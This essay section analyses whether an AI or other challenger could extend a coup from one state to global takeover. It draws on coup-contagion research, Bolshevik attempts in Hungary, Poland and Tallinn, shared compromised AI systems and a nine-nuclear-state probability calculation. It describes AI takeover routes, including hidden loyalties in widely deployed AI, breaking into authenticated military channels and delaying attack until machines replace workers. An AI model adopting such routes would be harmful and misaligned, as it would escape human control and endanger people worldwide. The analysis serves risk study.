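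It isn't obvious which side this helps. Vaguer information made the students in the Norwegian experiment more cautious, and caution among officers helps whoever already holds the palace. A challenger who can't win by announcing victory may have to fight to show his strength, which would make coups bloodier and give small forces less of an advantage.

Officers could respond to faked public broadcasts by trusting only channels that are hard to forge, such as a military network with coded authentication. Anyone who controlled such a channel would then have much of the power that control of a radio station once gave, so an AI would gain more by breaking into one than by flooding the internet with fakes.

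The agents in the Hugging Face incident had this problem on a small scale. Anyone on their message board could post under another agent's name. After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, some agents began cryptographically signing important messages. METR counted 429 signed messages that day, and found an agent that seems to have acted on one without checking the signature.

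## From one state to all of humanity

When Niger's Presidential Guard seized President Bazoum in July 2023, every general in Niger had to decide whether to back the guard, resist it or wait. Generals in neighboring Algeria and Nigeria did not have to make that choice, because a new ruler in Niamey did not change who commanded them. An AI that copied the guard's method perfectly would gain only one state, leaving more than 190 others outside its control.

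### Why a coup stops at the border

A state is easy to seize partly because so much of it is already run from one place. In Ghana in 1966, brigades, police posts and ministries took their orders from Accra. The plotters could take control of the whole organisation by replacing a few people at the top, because most officials obey whoever holds an office. On the morning of the coup, nearly everyone also expected Ghana to have a single government a week later, though they didn't know who would lead it. In Singh's coordination game, officers go along with a side they dislike because they expect to end up under the same government as their colleagues.

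A group that captured the United Nations headquarters in New York would gain almost no power, even though the UN is the nearest thing to a world government. The Secretary-General commands no army. Member states lend the UN its peacekeepers and can withdraw them, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto the use of force. The governments of all 193 member states would continue to run their own countries.

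Fear of backing the loser also works differently abroad. If a junta took over in Washington and asked a French general for his obedience, he would expect his fellow officers all to keep taking orders from Paris, so the same fear would keep him loyal to Paris.

Alliances weaken this barrier a little. An American general commands NATO's forces in Europe, and a junta in Washington would inherit bases in dozens of countries. But Polish and Italian soldiers follow NATO's orders because their own governments tell them to, and those governments could withdraw that instruction. Even an empire's provinces may not obey whoever seizes the capital. Finland, which had been part of the Russian Empire, declared independence a month after the Bolsheviks took Petrograd.

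Nine states have nuclear weapons, each with its own chain of command: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. At least three coup attempts have taken place in nuclear-armed states. French generals in Algiers rebelled in 1961 and failed within days, Soviet plotters failed in 1991, and Pervez Musharraf succeeded in Pakistan in 1999. Musharraf gained control of Pakistan's arsenal but not of India's armed forces.

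### Whether one coup leads to others

A challenger might not need a world chain of command if a coup in one country set off coups elsewhere. Political scientists call this coup contagion. It is hard to detect because neighbouring countries often have the same problems. If coups are ten times as common in Latin America as in Europe, a Latin American coup is far more likely than a European one to be followed soon by another in its region, even if neither coup influences the other.

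In an early worldwide study, Li and Thompson (1975) found signs of contagion within regions between 1946 and 1970. Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, object that the study did not account for some regions and periods being more prone to coups than others. They reran the test with Powell and Thyne's data for 1950 to 2010, always controlling for region and time. To avoid a result that depended on one choice of method, they varied the other controls, the period over which a foreign coup might have an effect (from one year to ten) and the kind of link between countries, such as a border, an alliance or trade. They ran every combination, almost 1.2 million statistical models.

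Only 2.1 per cent of the models showed a statistically significant tendency for coups to spread. If foreign coups had no effect, chance would produce about 2.5 per cent, though this comparison is rough because all the models draw on the same data. Models that linked countries through trade gave the most support to contagion, but only about one in six of them was significant. By contrast, Miller and colleagues found good evidence that protests, strikes and moves to democracy spread across borders.

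They suggest that protesters have more to learn from abroad than officers do. Protesters are numerous and scattered, and a successful revolt in a neighboring country can show them what to do and when. Officers already know how to use force, can talk to one another directly, and care mostly about what their colleagues will do.

Interviews support this. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Singh (2022) reports that officers who had plotted coups in West Africa knew about coups in other countries but did not consider them relevant to their own chances. He wrote after six successful and three failed attempts between February 2021 and February 2022. All eight countries involved were among those with the most attempts since 1950, so plotters there did not need a foreign example. Singh attributes the cluster to past coups, poverty and regimes that were neither fully democratic nor highly repressive.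 He also cites Miller and colleagues' statistical work, so the two articles are not entirely independent evidence.

Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell disagree, arguing in allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* that plotters do watch one another but may wait years before they act. Egypt's Free Officers overthrew King Farouk in 1952. Their imitators in Iraq succeeded six years later, after Nasser had become a hero across the region, and others followed in Yemen, Libya and Sudan between 1962 and 1969. Statistical tests that cover only the following one to three years would miss all of these.

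This is a reasonable criticism of many studies, but it applies less to Miller and colleagues, whose longest window was ten years. That is long enough to include Iraq's coup but not Libya's, which Good Authority notes came 17 years after Egypt's. A worldwide average could also hide a few real cases of imitation.

Governments watch foreign coups too, and their precautions may prevent some imitation. Within a day of Gabon's coup in August 2023, Cameroon's president reshuffled senior defence officials and Rwanda's president retired twelve generals, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion* (2023). In one five-week period, six African governments announced foiled coup plots and used them to justify arrests, after six months without any such accusation in sub-Saharan Africa. Good Authority's *Will Turkey's coup attempt prompt others nearby?* explains that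 such repression spreads within regions because leaders fear that coups will spread. Miller and colleagues found that rulers divided their forces among slightly more organisations when coups were common in their region. But dividing them did not seem to reduce the number of attempts, so it probably does not explain the lack of contagion.

A coup could also encourage others if foreign governments leave it unpunished, because officers elsewhere may then expect to escape punishment too. Singh thinks the threat of sanctions helped reduce coup attempts from about nine a year during the Cold War to 3.7 a year since, and that this threat has weakened. Ben Hammou and Powell think unpunished coups are already encouraging others in Africa. They also point to growing public support for army rule. In Benin, support rose from under 11 per cent in a survey that ended in 2013 to about a third.

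Even if they are right, contagion gives the original plotters no control over their imitators. Nasser's example helped inspire Iraq's coup, but General Abd al-Karim Qasim, who took power there, refused to unite with Egypt and became Nasser's rival. Syria united with Egypt in 1958 but left after its own coup in 1961. A challenger who wanted to govern the world would have to make the new juntas obey him, even though they would have armies they could use to resist him.

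### Hungary, Poland and Estonia

The Bolsheviks tried to extend their power abroad. They believed revolution in Russia could not survive unless it spread, and in March 1919 they founded the Communist International (Comintern) to coordinate communist parties in other countries.

Their best early chance came in Hungary that month. The Allies demanded that Hungary withdraw its troops from more territory in the east, and the government resigned. The Social Democrats agreed to govern with the Communists, whose leader, Béla Kun, was in prison. Kun had become a Bolshevik as a prisoner of war in Russia. He gained power in a day without a battle, even more easily than the Bolsheviks had in Petrograd.

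Kun's government lasted 133 days. It took office partly because Hungarians hoped that Russia would help them resist the Allies, but the Red Army was fighting to survive in Ukraine and never reached Hungary. Kun also turned large estates into state farms instead of dividing them among the peasants, so he had less to offer rural recruits than Lenin did. Hungary's army advanced into Slovakia but lost to Romania in July, and Romanian troops entered Budapest in early August.

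In Poland the Bolsheviks relied on an invasion. Polish forces had marched into Ukraine in April 1920 and taken Kiev. The Red Army drove them back, and Lenin then decided to send it on to Warsaw, hoping to start a revolution in Poland and perhaps in Germany. Polish communists who travelled with the army set up a committee at Białystok to govern the country. But few Polish workers rose to support it, and many volunteered to fight the Russians.

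Each side had somewhat more than 100,000 soldiers near Warsaw in August. The Red Army had millions more men, but it could feed and move few of them so far from home. Its forces were badly spread out, and the Poles counter-attacked through a gap. The Bolsheviks lost roughly 100,000 men, most of them captured or interned in Germany, and the war ended, for many years, their hope of spreading revolution west by force.

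The rising in Tallinn, Estonia's capital, looked more like a coup. At about 5 a.m. on 1 December 1924, 279 armed insurgents, supported by several dozen sympathisers, attacked sites across the city. The Comintern had ordered the attempt, and many of the insurgents had come secretly from the Soviet Union. They had pistols, rifles, grenades and a few light machine guns. They briefly held a military airfield and the castle where the government sat. But when they threw grenades into a military academy dormitory, the cadets fought back and the attackers fled. Between 500 and 700 soldiers and cadets put down the rising within about five hours. About 125 insurgents and 26 defenders died.

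| | Force on the revolutionary side | Time | Main reasons for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 1919 | A coalition government and its army | 133 days | Defeat by Romania, no Russian help, little for peasants |
| Poland, 1920 | Over 100,000 soldiers near Warsaw | About two months inside Poland and its borderlands | Polish resistance, overstretched forces |
| Tallinn, 1924 | 279 armed insurgents | About five hours | Loyal troops, no mass rising |

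The Tallinn force was large enough by the standards of successful coups, since 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey in 1967. It failed because Estonia's soldiers neither joined it nor stood aside. Unlike the Petrograd garrison, they had good reason to fear a communist victory. They had fought Soviet Russia for their country's independence only a few years earlier and would probably have lost it under the insurgents.

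Communist parties eventually governed about a third of humanity, but in most places they came to power with the help of Soviet troops or by winning civil wars. They did not form a single state. China broke with the Soviet Union, and in 1969 the two nuclear powers fought on their border.

### Starting from the leading state

The usual reply is that AI could make one state so strong that it would no longer need other countries' consent. Forethought argues that a successful coup in the country that leads in AI, currently the United States and possibly China in future, could let the new rulers take control of the rest of the world. On this view, someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup there.

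The argument depends on how much work AI could do. Forethought estimates that if AI systems used computation as efficiently as the human brain, one company could run one to ten billion copies by 2030. Each could work about five times as many hours as a person, giving the company the equivalent of five to 50 billion workers. Whoever controlled them could direct far more effort at weapons and hacking than the entire world does now. AI might also speed up AI research, so a lead of a few months could grow too large for rivals to close.

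Coups show how someone might get control of the leading state, but they provide little evidence about what would follow. The rest of the argument depends on whether that state's lead would grow large enough before other states responded. The billions of workers Forethought envisions would mostly be software at first. They might design a weapon in a week, but someone would still have to build factories, obtain materials and test it. Forethought expects robots to do that work too, and cites an estimate that a humanoid robot's running costs could fall from $18 an hour to less than $1. Building millions of robots would take time, and some of the work could be visible from satellites.

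The coup could also damage the lead. Engineers might refuse to work for the new rulers, and allies that supply chip-making machines might stop exporting them. A leader already in office who slowly replaced officials with loyal AI systems would cause less disruption and alarm.

Foreign governments that expected to be helpless in a few years would have a reason to act early. Sudduth's model of purges has the same structure. If a rival has a 20 per cent chance of stopping the leading state now, by sabotage or war, and a 2 per cent chance later, waiting is the worse choice even though the odds are already poor. Whether the rival would attack also depends on the consequences of failure, which could include its own destruction if both sides have nuclear weapons.

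The years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, are a partial test of whether a decisive weapon brings world dominance. It did not in this case, since the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. But the United States had few bombs at first and did not try to conquer its rival, so the case shows little about what a junta with a larger lead and fewer scruples could do.

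### The same AI in many states

Another reply is that one challenger could gain a foothold in many countries at once if their armies, ministries and power companies used the same AI system and it had a hidden loyalty or flaw. Forethought notes that an entire AI workforce could come from a few compromised systems. It is discussing a coup in one state, but nothing in the technology limits copies of those systems to one country.

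Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, is a precedent for a compromised supplier. The CIA secretly owned it for decades, along with West German intelligence for much of that time. The agencies could read many of those countries' secret messages, and most customers never found out. But the Soviet Union and China did not buy the machines, and reading a government's messages gives much less power than commanding its army.

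The main nuclear rivals would probably avoid one another's military AI for the same reason. They might still train their own systems by similar methods, and in Christiano's account of AI takeover, similar training could produce the same flaw in systems from different companies. But systems with the same flaw would not necessarily have the same aims, and two that each sought power might fight over it, as Egypt and Iraq did after their similar revolutions.

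The routes differ in how long they take and how much warning they give.

| Route | Time needed | Visibility | Likely foreign response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A series of coups, each inspired by the last | Years, and perhaps decades | Each coup is public | Rulers purge suspects, and neighbours may intervene |
| Dominance from the leading state | Unknown; depends on how fast its lead grows | A coup is public, but a leader's gradual seizure of power may not be | Sanctions, sabotage, an arms race or war |
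| One AI system in many states | Perhaps years of adoption, then possibly hours | Low until the systems act | Little beforehand; afterwards, people shut systems down where they still can |

Nuclear deterrence affects each route differently. It makes openly conquering a nuclear-armed state extremely dangerous, which is a serious obstacle to dominating the world from the leading state. It also protects anyone who has already seized such a state, because no neighbour would send troops to reverse a coup in Washington or Beijing the way Nigeria did in Benin. Deterrence may not work against a hidden AI system, because a government has to know whom to threaten. The attacker must also have something to lose. If an AI's copies ran in the cities of every nuclear power, a government might find it hard to punish the AI without harming its own country.

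A state far ahead in technology might also try to disable its rivals' weapons before they could fire. Submarines make that difficult because the attacker would have to find nearly all of them at once, and it could lose several cities if it made a single mistake.

### An illustration with nine states

A small calculation shows how much a common cause could matter. Suppose a challenger tries to seize all nine nuclear-armed states and has an even chance in each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all nine succeed is

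(1/2)⁹ = 1/512,

or about 0.2 per cent. Now suppose that one flaw in a shared AI system decides every attempt. With probability one half it works everywhere, and otherwise it works nowhere. Each state still has an even chance of falling, but the chance that all nine fall together is now one half.

Cases in between are more plausible. Let *q* be the probability that a common cause decides all nine attempts, and let the attempts be independent otherwise. The chance of nine successes is then

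*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)/512.

| Probability of a common cause (*q*) | Chance that all nine fall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 25.1% |
| 100% | 50% |

Even a one-in-ten chance of a common cause makes complete success about 26 times as likely. This suggests that people worried about takeover should care a good deal about whether the world's armies depend on the same AI, as well as how secure each army is.

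The even odds are invented, not taken from the success rate of recorded coups, so none of these figures is a forecast. Nobody knows the odds in China or France. The attempts also would not be independent. If one government fell, the other eight would probably arrest suspects, disconnect systems and put their forces on alert, which could push the chance of nine successes below one in 512. But the challenger would have more resources after each success, so later seizures might become easier.

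The number nine is also arbitrary. If Forethought is right about the leading state, a takeover might need only one or two of the nine states. It might instead need much more than all nine. A challenger who held nine capitals would still face 184 other UN member states, and companies and billions of people who could refuse to cooperate. After the Bolsheviks took Russia's capital, they needed more than three years of civil war to secure that one country.

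### Ruling humanity, disempowering it or destroying it

How much a challenger needs depends on what it wants to do with humanity. Ruling humanity means giving orders that people in every country follow. This requires officials or machines to carry out the orders, a way to check whether people obey, and force against those who don't. Coups are most relevant to this aim because they show how a new ruler can inherit people who are already used to obeying. A ruler of the world would lack that advantage, since nobody in Brazil or Japan, for example, is used to obeying one.

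Disempowering humanity means leaving people unable to change what happens to them. An AI could do this without governing anyone. It might control the main weapons, the data centres and enough industry to supply itself, and ignore what people did elsewhere as long as they could not interfere. Many AI systems might also end up sharing this kind of power, with none in command. Local governments could still collect taxes and run schools. A challenger with this aim would have to prevent every nuclear-armed government from attacking what it needed, but it would not need all 193 governments to obey it.

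Destroying humanity would not require anyone's obedience. A pathogen, for example, could spread between countries without the support of any army or government. The lack of a world chain of command makes humanity hard to rule from one place, but it gives much less protection against destruction. It could even make things worse, because no one could order every country to take the same precautions. Coups provide almost no evidence about this danger, since their plotters want a living country to govern. An AI might also need living people, at least while they run its power stations and make its chips. If it foresaw this, it would have a reason to delay an attack until machines could do the work.
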